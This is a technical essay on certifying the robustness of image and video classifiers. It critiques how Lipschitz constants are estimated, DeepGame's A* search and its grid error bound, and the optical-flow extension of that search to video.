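Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, give an example of how softmax flattens large scores. They varied eight pixels in an image of a handwritten 0. The raw score for "0" started at 11.8 and ranged from 7.0 to 13.4, while the probability started at 99.95% and ranged from 74.36% to 99.98%. Raising the score from 11.8 to 13.4 therefore added only 0.03 percentage points to the probability.

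Either kind of margin gives an admissible estimate if it is divided by constants of the same kind. Dividing a raw margin by constants for probabilities can overestimate the remaining distance. In the two-label example, this would give an estimate of 10 / 10 = 1, when the label might change at a distance of 0.5.

### Global and local constants

A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, while a local one holds only within a region, usually a ball around one image. The local constant is often much smaller because it doesn't have to cover steep parts of the function elsewhere. Suppose the margin at an image is 1 and falls by at most 1 per unit of distance within a radius of 0.3, but by up to 20 per unit farther out. The margin could then fall to 0.7 at the edge of the ball and reach zero 0.035 beyond it, at a distance of 0.335. Dividing the margin by the local constant gives 1, which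 overstates the safe distance. Weng and colleagues therefore cap the result at the radius R of the ball, which is 0.3 here.

The cap has to be tighter in an A* search because the search moves away from the centre. An image at distance s from the original may be only R − s from the edge of the ball, so its estimate can't exceed R − s. Its total, s plus the estimate, therefore can't exceed R, and neither can the lower bound while such an image is in the frontier. Going beyond R requires a Lipschitz constant for a larger ball, and that constant is usually larger.

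Computing a new local constant around every image in the search would avoid this limit, but it would be slow. About 1.2 million grid images are two moves from an MNIST image, and at ten seconds each, computing their constants would take about 139 days on one processor.

### Methods that guarantee an upper bound

Computing the smallest valid Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, as Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) note in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*. Practical methods instead look for an upper bound that is easier to compute.

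The simplest way to bound the Lipschitz constant is to multiply the norms of the layers. In L2, the norm of a layer's weight matrix is the most by which the layer can stretch a distance. ReLU units never stretch distances, so the product is an upper bound on the constant for the whole input space. The bound can be very loose, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first entry by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave distances between positive inputs unchanged, and the true constant is 1. In the experiments in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, safe distances computed from such products were often close to zero for deep networks.

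*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which analyses all the layers together. For a ReLU, tanh or sigmoid unit, the change in output is always between 0 and 1 times the change in input. LipSDP expresses this as a quadratic inequality for each unit and adds the inequalities with adjustable weights. It then finds the weights that prove the smallest constant by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices whose global optimum solvers can find. The result is a guaranteed upper bound on the network's L2 Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

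The most accurate version of LipSDP also uses inequalities for pairs of units, which depend on a false lemma. The lemma implies that the difference between two units' output changes is always between 0 and 1 times the difference between their input changes. But if one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1, its output rises by 1, and if another's input rises from −2 to 0, its output stays at 0. The difference between the input changes is 1 − 2 = −1 and the difference between the output changes is 1 − 0 = 1, so the ratio is −1. Fazlyab and colleagues found that this version came very close to a simple lower bound on the true constant, but without a valid proof it can't support a certificate. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents it as an upper bound and cites the same lemma. The version with one weight per unit doesn't need the lemma.

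An L2 constant also works for L1, because the L1 size of a change is never smaller than its L2 size. Converting it to L∞ multiplies it by the square root of the number of entries, a factor of 28 for an MNIST image, so the L∞ constant can be loose even when the L2 constant is tight.

LipSDP's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. The number of weights ranges from one per layer in the least accurate version to roughly the square of the number of hidden units in the most accurate. Xue and colleagues split the large matrix constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which loses no accuracy and saves the most time in deep networks. Still, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that LipSDP is very hard to apply to the deep, wide networks used in practice, and that its faster variants scale much worse than products of norms. For a large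 current network, the product of norms is therefore still the easiest guaranteed global constant to obtain, although it is also the loosest.

Fast-Lip, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, computes an upper bound on the network's local Lipschitz constant in a ball around the image. It first bounds the input of every ReLU over the ball. If a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, its derivative is fixed at 1 or 0. For the remaining ReLUs, Fast-Lip allows for both values and takes the worst case through the layers. In a larger ball, more ReLUs have inputs that could take either sign, so the bound grows.

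On small networks, Fast-Lip and a companion method, Fast-Lin, gave lower bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact distance and ran more than 10,000 times faster than an exact solver. They handled networks of up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core. That is fast enough to run once per image, and A* needs only one ball around the original if the search respects the cap.

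### Methods that estimate the constant from samples

DeepGO, the tool by Ruan and colleagues, finds the lowest and highest values that a network's output can take when some input entries vary. To find the lowest value over one entry, it evaluates the network at several points and draws lines falling away from each on both sides with slope K, forming a sawtooth. If K is a valid Lipschitz constant, the output can't go below the sawtooth. DeepGO then evaluates the network where the sawtooth is lowest, redraws the lines, and repeats until the sawtooth's lowest point is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest value found. For several entries, it nests these searches.

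A smaller K makes the search faster, so DeepGO can set K during the search. It takes the steepest slope between neighbouring points evaluated so far and multiplies it by a factor greater than 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this K exceeds the true constant in the limit, as the points fill the interval. But the search stops after finitely many points, when K may still be too small.

Suppose the function is 1.0 at 0, 0.9 at 0.5 and 1.0 at 1, and the factor is 1.5. The steepest slope is 0.2, so K is 0.3 and the lowest tooth is at 0.875. This is 0.025 below the lowest value found, so a search with a tolerance of 0.05 would stop. If the function has a narrow dip to 0.2 near 0.25, DeepGO misses it and reports a false lower bound. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule in the later tool DeepAgn, with the same argument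 about the limit. Wu and colleagues name DeepGO as one source of constants for DeepGame, but a constant from the dynamic rule wouldn't make DeepGame's estimate provably admissible.

CLEVER, by Weng and colleagues, estimates a local Lipschitz constant from gradients. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points in a ball around the image and records the largest gradient norm of the score difference in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, and takes the fitted limit as the constant. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by this constant, capped at the radius of the ball. CLEVER runs on networks far too large for exact solvers, but its score only estimates a lower bound on the distance to the closest adversarial example and is not guaranteed to be one.

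The paper's own results include clear errors. On the image network Inception-v3, with the least likely label as the target, the L2 score exceeded the distance of an adversarial example found by the CW attack for 25% of images. Weng and colleagues describe the differences as fairly small, but on a small CIFAR-10 network, with the runner-up label as the target, the average score was 0.599 and the average distance found by CW was 0.262. The fitted distribution passed a statistical test on nearly all images, so a good fit to the samples didn't ensure a valid limit.

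Estimating the Lipschitz constant from slopes between pairs of random points worked much worse. On a convolutional MNIST network, with the least likely label as the target, these slopes implied an average safe distance of 9.9, but CW found adversarial examples at an average distance of 2.4. DeepGO also uses slopes between pairs of points, but it varies one entry at a time.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed how the error could become arbitrarily large. Suppose we take a network that is easy to fool and add a layer that rounds each pixel to one of 256 evenly spaced values. Images stored with 8 bits per channel already use these values, so the network works as before and is just as easy to fool. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, and random points almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER measures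 a gradient of zero and rates the network as extremely robust.

CLEVER is meant only for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a staircase has none. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which do have a constant. The narrower the ramps, the less likely CLEVER's samples are to hit one, so its estimate of the bound is not a guaranteed bound. This is a mathematical argument, and Goodfellow didn't report measurements on a trained network. He also pointed out that saturated sigmoid units can have gradients so small that a computer rounds them to zero, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

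*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method uses raw scores, which avoids saturation in the final layer, and that its many random samples are likely to escape small regions with misleading gradients. For staircase-like layers, it substitutes a smooth function when computing gradients. This handles a rounding layer that the user knows about, but the score is still not a guarantee. In A*, a constant close to zero would produce huge estimates of the remaining distance, and the search would report a large safe distance for a fragile network.

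Estimates learned from data raise a similar problem. In _Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*_ (ICLR 2026), Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) trained neural networks to estimate distances in simplified versions of Rubik's Cube. Only about one estimate in a million overshot. They proved that the path A* returns is longer than the shortest path by at most the largest overshoot on a shortest path. These results are useful for solving puzzles, but a certificate would require a proven limit on the overshoot. At the same error rate, the estimate would be too high for about 640 of the roughly 640 million grid images three moves from an MNIST image.

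### The cost of a loose constant

Wu and colleagues write that DeepGame needs only a "not necessarily tight" Lipschitz constant, and that a loose one is quite easy to compute. They are right that looseness doesn't affect safety, because raising a valid constant only lowers the estimate, which remains admissible. But they understate how much a tighter constant helps when they say it "can improve performance".

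If A* starts from an MNIST image with L1 distance and a step size of 0.1, and the constants are so loose that every estimate is below one step, it must expand every image up to two moves away to reach a lower bound of 0.3. This requires querying the network on every image three moves away. A distance of 0.3 allows a single pixel to change by 76 grey levels out of 255. If instead the constants add up to 3.3 and the margin between probabilities is close to 1, the estimate at the original image gives the same bound after one query.

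A loose constant also requires a finer grid if the result is to cover inputs between grid points. For this, Wu and colleagues limit the step size to an amount proportional to the margin divided by the sum of the constants. If the constants are ten times as large, the steps must be a tenth of the size, and an adversarial example that was five moves away becomes fifty moves away. Wu and colleagues write that the number of grid points is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, but their condition implies that it grows with the constant.

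## What is proved when DeepGame stops

If DeepGame's A* search selects an adversarial image, it stops and returns that image's distance. It also stops once it has explored the tree of moves down to a chosen depth, and then returns the distance at that depth as a lower bound. Both results concern the grid radius. To extend them to all images, Wu and colleagues prove that the grid radius is within half a grid width of the maximum safe radius.

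### Half a grid width

The grid width is the distance between opposite corners of a grid cell. For an image with n entries and a step size of τ, it is nτ in L1, √n × τ in L2 and τ in L∞. Wu and colleagues write it as d(k, τ), where k is the norm. For a grey image of 784 pixels with τ = 0.1, half the grid width is 39.2 in L1, 1.4 in L2 and 0.05 in L∞.

The L1 error of 39.2 is enough to turn 39 black pixels white. DeepGame's attack on MNIST changed about six pixels on average, which is an L1 distance of at most about six. For a typical image, the theorem would place the maximum safe radius between −33 and 6, so it would give no useful lower bound. The L2 error of 1.4 corresponds to turning about two black pixels white. The error is small only in L∞, compared with the changes people usually study.

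A finer grid has a smaller error. To reduce the error to 0.1 for the same image, the step size has to be at most 0.2 in L∞, 0.007 in L2 and 0.00026 in L1. The L1 step is about a fifteenth of one grey level in an ordinary image file.

The error doesn't matter if no input can fall between grid points. Image files usually store each entry as one of 256 levels, so a grid with step size 1/255 around such an image contains every other image in the same format. The grid radius is then exactly the quantity a user would want. However, the search becomes much deeper, since changing one pixel by 0.1 takes about 25 steps.

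### The proof

The proof assumes that every grid image in the searched region is what Wu and colleagues call a misclassification aggregator: if any image within half a grid width of it is wrongly labelled, the grid image is wrongly labelled too. So a grid image that keeps the original label has no adversarial example within half a grid width.

1. Every grid image is an ordinary image, so the maximum safe radius is at most the grid radius.
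2. Let x be the closest adversarial example. Round the change in each entry to the nearest multiple of τ. No entry moves by more than τ/2, so the resulting grid image x′ is within half a grid width of x.
3. Since x is wrongly labelled, the assumption implies that x′ is wrongly labelled too.
4. By the triangle inequality, x′ is no farther from the original than the maximum safe radius plus half a grid width. The grid radius can't be larger than the distance to x′.

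Together these steps give

grid radius − ½d(k, τ) ≤ maximum safe radius ≤ grid radius.

Lipschitz constants are supposed to guarantee the assumption. They give each grid image a safe distance, which is the margin divided by the largest sum of constants, and the theorem requires this distance to be at least half a grid width at every grid image in the region. Huang's slides state the same condition. The condition also fills a small gap in step 3 when the radius concerns one particular wrong label. The aggregator property alone would allow x′ to have some other wrong label, but under the Lipschitz condition x and x′ have the same label.

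The conclusion follows from the assumption, but the assumption almost never holds when there is a grid radius to correct. This objection and the ones below don't come from a published critique, and there appears to be no published correction of the theorem or reply to such objections.

### Neighbouring grid images with different labels

If the region contains an adversarial grid image, DeepGame can reach it from the original by changing one entry at a time, always towards that image. The label is right for the original and wrong for the adversarial image, so some step must change it. The images before and after that step, a and b, are τ apart in every norm.

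Half a grid width in L1 is nτ/2, which is at least τ for any image with two or more entries. In L2 it is √n × τ/2, which is at least τ for any image with four or more entries. In both cases b is an adversarial example within half a grid width of a, although a keeps the original label, which the aggregator property rules out. For the 784-pixel image with τ = 0.1, the property would require a to be safe up to an L2 distance of 1.4, but b is 0.1 away.

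In L1 and L2, the assumption can therefore hold for a realistic image only if the region contains no adversarial grid image. In that case, there is no distance to such an image for the theorem to correct.

In L∞, half a grid width is τ/2, so b lies outside the ball around a. But the Lipschitz condition applies to b too, so each point's label must hold up to τ/2 from that point. The midpoint is exactly τ/2 from both, so the two labels must tie there. This happens only if the margin falls at the fastest permitted rate all the way from a to the midpoint and then grows at that rate in favour of the other label.

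The L∞ case can be fixed by applying the condition only to grid images that keep the original label. Suppose an image has one entry, the step size is 0.1, and the label changes when the entry has risen by 0.06. The original image keeps its label for changes of up to 0.05, as the condition requires. The grid radius is 0.1, which is within 0.05 of the true radius of 0.06. This fix doesn't help in L1 or L2, where *a* itself fails the condition.

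If the condition holds and no grid image in the region is adversarial, the region contains no adversarial examples at all, because every image in it is within half a grid width of a grid image whose surroundings are safe. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, the SafeCV paper, had already stated its theorem in this form. It suggests reducing the step size until either an adversarial grid image is found, which shows that the network is unsafe, or all grid images meet the condition, which shows that it is safe.

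SafeCV's version has a different flaw, which is that its L1 balls of radius τ/2 don't cover a cell with two or more entries. The centre of a cell with n entries is nτ/2 from every corner, so an adversarial example there would lie outside all the balls. The paper notes that another norm can be used if its balls cover the region, and L∞ balls do. DeepGame's larger radius covers the cell in every norm, but in L1 and L2 its balls also contain the neighbouring grid images.

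SafeCV's rule for choosing the step size can't be satisfied either. It limits τ to 2ℓ/ħ, where ħ is the Lipschitz constant and ℓ is the smallest difference in confidence between any two images with different labels. Two images just on either side of a decision boundary have almost the same confidence, so no positive ℓ exists for a continuous network. The paper suggests estimating ℓ from training and test images, which would normally give a positive number but wouldn't guarantee anything about the images between them.

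### Checking only the original image

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) restates the error bound for an extension of DeepGame to video. Its condition on the step size uses only the margin of the original input. An adversarial grid point elsewhere therefore no longer violates the condition, which avoids the contradiction but leaves step 3 of the proof unsupported.

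A classifier with one input entry shows how wrong the bound can then be. The entry starts at 0 and can rise to 1, the step size is 0.2, and the Lipschitz constants add up to 5. The margin in favour of the original label takes the following values and is linear between them.

| Entry | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

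The margin never changes by more than 5 per unit, so the constants are valid. The grid width, 0.2, is no more than the original margin divided by 5, so the condition holds. The only adversarial grid point is at 1, and the error bound places the maximum safe radius between 0.9 and 1. But the label changes at 0.28. The condition in the DeepGame paper rules out this grid, because the grid point at 0.2 is safe only up to a distance of 0.08, which is less than half a grid width (0.1).

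Wu and Kwiatkowska also write that their lower bound covers all inputs within it, "not just a discrete subset". But A* computes a lower bound on the grid radius, and by their theorem the maximum safe radius can be half a grid width smaller, so the bound can't apply unchanged to both radii.

### Straight-line distances don't add up

A* may fail to find the closest adversarial image even among the grid points. As Stein and colleagues state, the guarantee of A* requires the cost of a path to be the sum of its step costs, and L2 distances don't add up this way. DeepGame adds its estimate of the remaining distance to the straight-line distance from the original image, so the total can exceed the distance to the closest adversarial image.

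An image with five black pixels shows that this can change the answer. The step size is 1, so each pixel is either black or white. Exactly two images are adversarial: the one with pixels 1 and 2 white, at an L2 distance of 1.41, and the one with pixels 3, 4 and 5 white, at 1.73. When only pixel 1 or only pixel 2 is white, the estimate is 1, which is exact because one more pixel has to change. The estimate is 0.1 at every other image that keeps the original label and 0 at the two adversarial images, so it never exceeds the true remaining distance.

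| White pixels | Distance + estimate = total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 3 (or 4, or 5) | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.41 + 0.1 = 1.51 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.41 + 0.1 = 1.51 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.73 + 0.1 = 1.83 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (adversarial) | 1.73 + 0 = 1.73 |

A* expands the original, then the three images in which only pixel 3, 4 or 5 is white. The nine images with two white pixels, excluding the one with pixels 1 and 2 white, each have a total of 1.51, and A* expands them next. The smallest total is now 1.73, so the search returns the image with pixels 3, 4 and 5 white. It never generated the closer adversarial image, because that would have required expanding an image with a total of 1.83 or 2. The running lower bound was already wrong after four expansions, when it rose to 1.51.

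The estimates in this example are plausible. If the two values of 1 are lowered to 0.98, a classifier with valid Lipschitz constants can produce all of them, and A* still returns 1.73. Wu and colleagues' main demonstration, on an MNIST image of a 4, also uses L2 distance.

The mistake is that the estimate measures the distance from the current image to the nearest adversarial one, when it should measure how much moving there adds to the distance from the original. Once pixel 1 is white, the nearest adversarial image is 1 away, but moving there adds only 0.41. An estimate for A* must not exceed this increase. In L2 the cost of a step also depends on the distance already covered, but this doesn't cause the mistake. _Optimal Factory Scheduling using Stochastic Dominance A*_ (2013) warns that A* may discard the beginning of a better path when costs depend on the path, but cites a result that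 A* remains optimal if a path with a lower cost now can't have a higher cost after the same further step. DeepGame's distances satisfy that condition because every route to an image gives the same distance.

### How large the error can be

On a direct route to the closest adversarial grid image, every step moves an entry farther from its original value. Let C be the distance from the original to the adversarial image, a the distance from the original to some image on the route, and b the distance from there to the adversarial image. In L1, a + b = C, so the problem doesn't arise. In L2, a² + b² is at most C², so a + b is at most √2 × C. In L∞, a and b are each at most C, so a + b is at most 2C.

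As in the proof for A*, until the search stops, the frontier contains an image on this route whose total is at most a + b. With an admissible estimate that is zero at adversarial images, A* therefore returns a distance of at most √2 times the grid radius in L2 and twice the grid radius in L∞. Dividing the smallest total by the same factor gives a lower bound on the grid radius.

A finer grid reduces the excess, because a route made of small steps can stay close to the straight line. If the closest adversarial grid image differs from the original in m entries, the returned distance exceeds the grid radius by at most √m × τ in L2 and τ in L∞. Suppose the step size in the five-pixel example is 0.1 and the closest adversarial image on the finer grid is still at distance 1.41. The search then can't return anything beyond about 1.56 (1.41 + 0.14), which rules out the image at 1.73.

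The excess would disappear if the search combined the two numbers differently. In L2, the total can be the square root of a² + h², where h is the estimate, and in L∞ it can be the larger of a and h. On the direct route these totals never exceed C. In the five-pixel example, the image with only pixel 1 white then has a total of 1.41 instead of 2, and A* finds the closer adversarial image. A* has already been generalised beyond addition. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) uses cost-algebraic A*, which allows other ways of combining costs as long as they preserve the order between costs, and which still finds an optimal path.

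These limits assume that the estimate is zero at adversarial images, which the printed formula doesn't guarantee. The resulting error is small if the constants are valid. In L1 and L2, the closest adversarial grid image has a neighbour one step nearer to the original that keeps the original label, so the estimate at the adversarial image is at most τ.

In L1, grid distances are normally whole multiples of τ, so a more distant adversarial image can at most tie with the closest one, although the running lower bound may be up to one step too high. In L2, the search can return a more distant image instead of the closest one. For example, an adversarial image at 1.41τ with an estimate of 0.5τ has a total of 1.91τ, while one at 1.73τ with an estimate of 0.1τ has a total of 1.83τ, so the search picks the more distant image.

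### Images at the same depth

The other stopping rule, which ends the search at a chosen depth, assumes that all images at the same depth are equally far from the original. In L2 this is false even at depth 2, where the distance can be 0, 1.41τ or 2τ, and the range widens with depth. Ten steps in the same direction on one pixel give a distance of 10τ, while ten steps on ten different pixels give 3.16τ.

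A safe lower bound is the distance to the nearest grid image that the search hasn't checked. After the search has checked every image up to depth m, this distance is (m + 1)τ in L1 and √(m + 1) × τ in L2. In L∞ it stays at τ until m reaches the number of entries in the image, since changing every entry by one step still gives an image τ away. The table gives these bounds for 784 pixels and τ = 0.1, ignoring steps cut short at 0 or 1.

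| All images checked up to depth | Grid radius at least, L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

If a program calculated the distance for level 10 using an image with one pixel moved ten steps, it would report an L2 bound of 1.0, even though it had not yet checked images with eleven pixels changed by one step each, which are at a distance of 0.33.

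Even depth 2 requires a large search. When every pixel of a 784-pixel image can move both up and down, 1,229,312 images are two steps away, 1,227,744 of them through steps on different pixels and 1,568 through two steps on the same pixel. Wu and colleagues allowed A* 1,000 expansions in their experiment on features, and the first expands the original image. If the search used the other 999 on images one step away, it would never generate about 162,000 of the images two steps away, and any of those could be adversarial. An MNIST image with many black pixels has fewer images at that depth, but still hundreds of thousands.

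Suppose the error bound did hold, so that subtracting half a grid width from a bound on the grid radius gave a bound on the maximum safe radius. For 784 pixels, half a grid width is 392 steps in L1 and 14 steps in L2. A finer grid makes each step shorter but doesn't reduce the number of steps. In L2, a search without a useful estimate would have to rule out every image within 14τ before the subtraction left a positive bound. These include all images in which 196 pixels have each moved by one step, and there are about 10^190 ways to choose those pixels.

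In L∞, the subtraction is only half a step. But to raise the bound on the grid radius above τ, the search has to rule out all of the roughly 10^374 images in which each pixel has moved up one step, moved down one step or stayed the same.

### Safe balls around the images explored

The Lipschitz estimate at the original image gives a guarantee that does not depend on the grid. It is the radius of a ball in which every input keeps the original label, including inputs between grid points. This holds in any norm for which the Lipschitz constants are valid. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys ten years of networks designed to make such certificates possible.

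The Lipschitz constants must be valid for the function the computer actually evaluates, including rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines how rounding affects certificates that rely on these constants. When Zhang and colleagues set the constant in DeepAgn to 0.1, which was too low, the tool reported a false safe radius. With constants of 1 or more, it found the correct radius, but larger constants required more iterations.

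Every other image that the search explores and that keeps the original label has its own ball. If the balls together cover everything within a distance R of the original, no adversarial example is closer than R. This holds even if the balls have different radii or the images don't form a complete grid. DeepGame already computes the margins, so the extra work is to check that the balls leave no gaps.

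With one entry, this can work well. Suppose the constants add up to 5, the original has a margin of 0.5, and its neighbours at −0.1 and +0.1 have margins of 0.4. The original is safe for changes up to 0.1, and each neighbour is safe for changes up to 0.08 from its own position. Together the three intervals cover every change up to 0.18 in either direction.

If the input has two entries and distance is measured in L2, the original has four neighbours. With the same margins as before, their balls still reach 0.18 along the axes but only 0.108 along the diagonals, so the certified radius rises from 0.1 to 0.108. With three entries, the neighbours' balls don't reach the diagonals, so the certified radius stays at 0.1.

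Balls in L∞ are cubes, which fit together without gaps. So if the original and all its neighbours, including the diagonal ones, are safe up to τ/2, every change up to 1.5τ is safe. Checking this takes 27 queries for three pixels, but 10^374 for 784 pixels.

Such coverings are a standard mathematical tool. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) covers the region around an input with balls small enough for a linear approximation of the margin to be accurate on each, and then bounds how many balls are necessary. For DeepGame, comparing volumes shows that if no ball has a radius larger than r, covering a ball of radius R in n dimensions takes at least (R/r)^n of them. For an image of 784 pixels whose values are not close to 0 or 1, covering a ball with a radius 10% larger than r takes at least about 10^32 balls.

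If no explored image has a larger safe ball than the original, exploring 1,000 images can extend the certified radius by at most 0.9%. Exploring all 1,229,312 images two steps away could extend it by at most 1.8%.

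## The same search applied to video

Wu and Kwiatkowska extended DeepGame from images to video in a 2020 paper at the computer vision conference CVPR. The search still runs on a grid around the original input, with a lower bound from A* and an upper bound from adversarial examples, but it measures distance between patterns of motion instead of between pixels. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu's 2020 doctoral thesis, gives a longer account and calls the tool DeepVideo.

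### Optical flow

Optical flow is the apparent motion of pixels between two frames. It gives two numbers for each pixel, the distances moved horizontally and vertically. If a ball moves three pixels right and one pixel down against a still background, the flow is (3, 1) at the ball's pixels and (0, 0) elsewhere. A video of ten frames has nine flows, one for each pair of consecutive frames.

Programs estimate flow by assuming that a moving point keeps its brightness. For small motions, this gives one equation per pixel:

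I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0.

Here u and v are the horizontal and vertical motion, I_x and I_y are the rates at which brightness changes to the right and downwards, and I_t is the rate at which it changes over time. Suppose brightness rises by 0.1 per pixel to the right, is constant downwards, and falls by 0.2 at this pixel between the two frames. Then 0.1u = 0.2, so the pattern has moved two pixels to the right. The equation doesn't determine v, because a vertical shift would leave the picture unchanged. To find v, programs need a further assumption, such as that neighbouring pixels move alike.

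Wu and Kwiatkowska change flows because a flow reflects both the content of the frames and how that content moves. The first player in their game chooses a flow, and the second changes it in steps of τ.

The tested network, however, takes frames as input rather than flows. VGG16, an image classifier, turns each frame into a list of features. An LSTM, a recurrent network, then processes these lists in order, carrying a memory from one frame to the next before assigning a label. The videos come from UCF101, a collection of 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 human actions, and the network uses one frame per second. To test a changed flow, the program has to turn it back into frames. It combines a frame with the changed flow to produce a new version of the next frame, a step Wu calls remapping.

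### A constant estimate

DeepGame used margins and Lipschitz constants to estimate the remaining distance. The video search instead uses the grid width, which is the same at every state. Adding the same number to each state's distance from the original flows doesn't change the order of the states, so the search expands the closest states first, as uniform-cost search does.

Searching in order of distance alone has one advantage over A* in DeepGame, where adding an estimate to a straight-line distance could lead to the wrong adversarial example. A search by distance alone reaches every state on a direct route to the closest adversarial grid point before any point farther away, so it can't miss that grid point.

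But the constant isn't admissible. A state one step from an adversarial one has a remaining distance of τ. VGG16 takes frames of 224 by 224 pixels, so even with one number per pixel a flow has 50,176 entries, and its grid width is 224τ in L2. The estimate is then 224 times the remaining distance in L2 and 50,176 times in L1. In L∞ the estimate equals τ, but the total can still be too high by τ, because moving a second entry by one step doesn't increase the largest change.

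The effect on the returned adversarial example is small. If the program sets the estimate to zero at adversarial states, it stops almost as soon as it generates one. The state it has just expanded is no farther from the original than the closest adversarial grid point, and the new state is one step from the expanded one, so the returned distance is at most τ too large.

The running lower bound can be off by much more. If the original is one step from an adversarial grid point, the grid radius is τ, but the smallest total is 224τ before the first expansion. To get a valid bound, the program has to leave out the estimate and use the smallest distance in the frontier.

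An estimate based on margins would have needed a constant for how fast the scores change with the flow. That constant would have to cover both the network and the remapping, and the paper leaves the remapping open.

### The bounds and the time they took

Wu and Kwiatkowska replaced Monte Carlo tree search with a gradient-based search to compute the upper bound. On a clip labelled HammerThrow, the upper bound was 5670.31 after 20 iterations, about 107 times the lower bound of 52.95 that A* reached after 1,000 iterations. On a FloorGymnastics clip, the bounds were 2100.45 and 146.61, a ratio of about 14. All these bounds are L2 distances between flows.

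A change of 52.95 spread evenly over the 50,176 entries of a single flow alters each entry by 0.24, and a change of 5670.31 alters each by 25.

The gradient search first computes how each frame affects the flow, which took around 30 minutes per frame. Each iteration then took minutes. A* slowed from minutes to hours as the search tree grew, as it had on images.

It is hard to see how 1,000 iterations could have established a bound of 52.95. If each move changes one entry, the original has at least 100,352 neighbours, far more than the search could expand. At best, the search would show that the grid radius is at least 1.41τ, so a bound of 52.95 would require a step size τ of about 37. The possible error for inputs between grid points is half a grid width, which would then be about 4,200, and subtracting it would leave no positive bound.

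Read literally, Wu's formula for a move shifts every entry of the chosen flow at once, each either up or down. A single move then has an L2 length of 224τ, and the original has 2^50,176 neighbours for each flow, too many for any program to finish the first expansion. A search that tries only some of these moves can finish, but its bound covers only the grid points that those moves reach.

Wu and Kwiatkowska also applied the search to changes in brightness, and reported a lower bound of 548.68 after ten iterations. This figure isn't comparable with 52.95. If every frame becomes brighter by the same amount, the same motion still satisfies the flow equation, so the distance between the flows should be zero.

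The figure does fit a distance between frames. It is within 0.01 of the square root of 2 × 3 × 224 × 224, which is the L2 distance produced by raising every colour entry in two frames by one unit. If the unit is one grey level out of 255, the change is invisible to a viewer. The L2 distance is large only because the change affects 301,056 entries.

### From flow to frames

Even apart from the error between grid points, Wu and Kwiatkowska's claim that every input within the lower bound is safe can't be true of videos in general. A still shot of a beach and a still shot of a piano both have zero flow everywhere, so the distance between them is zero. The claim can cover at most the videos that the remapping produces from the original frames and a changed flow.

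The proof has a gap even for those videos. To cover flows between grid points, it has to show that two videos with similar flows get the same label. It multiplies Lipschitz constants by the distance between the videos' frames, but the grid's step size controls the distance between their flows. The paper and the thesis both leave the relation between the two distances open, saying that it depends on how the program extracts the flow. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) class both the image and video searches as incomplete methods that rely on an overestimate of the network's Lipschitz constant. For video, this constant covers only the step from frames to scores.

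The effect of a change in flow on the frame can vary widely within a single picture. In a uniformly grey area, a small change in flow has no effect. At a sharp edge between black and white, changing the flow by one pixel can change an entry of the frame from 0 to 1.

Some kinds of remapping do have a usable limit. Suppose the program builds each new frame by copying pixels from the original previous frame, shifted according to the flow, and interpolating linearly between them. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and flow is in pixels, an entry changes by at most 1 for each pixel of horizontal or vertical shift. The L2 distance between frames is then at most √2 times the distance between flows for grey video, or √6 (about 2.45) times for colour. Multiplying the network's constants by this factor would close the gap.

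But copied pixels can't show anything that has just come into view, so this procedure wouldn't reproduce the original video exactly even with the original flows. The program would have to store the differences and add them back.

The new video also may not have the flow that the search chose. If the program changes frame 2 to fit a new flow from frame 1, it also changes the flow from frame 2 to frame 3. In areas where the flow equation leaves part of the motion undetermined, extracting the flow again may give a different flow. Wu's thesis defines the grid radius using the distance to the chosen flows, while the game's score uses the distance to the flows of the new video. A video that the network mislabels is a genuine adversarial example, but its distance, and therefore the upper bound, depends on which flows the program compares.

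### Later verification of video classifiers

Later methods put limits on the pixels themselves. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe the flow study as the only earlier formal verification of video classifiers besides their own work. Their method, VolumeStar, represents a set of videos as one central video plus adjustable amounts of other videos, with linear limits on those amounts. It computes exactly how a layer of weighted sums transforms the set. For ReLU units, it can use a slightly larger set that is easier to compute. If every output in the final set gives the right label, the network classifies every video in the original set correctly.

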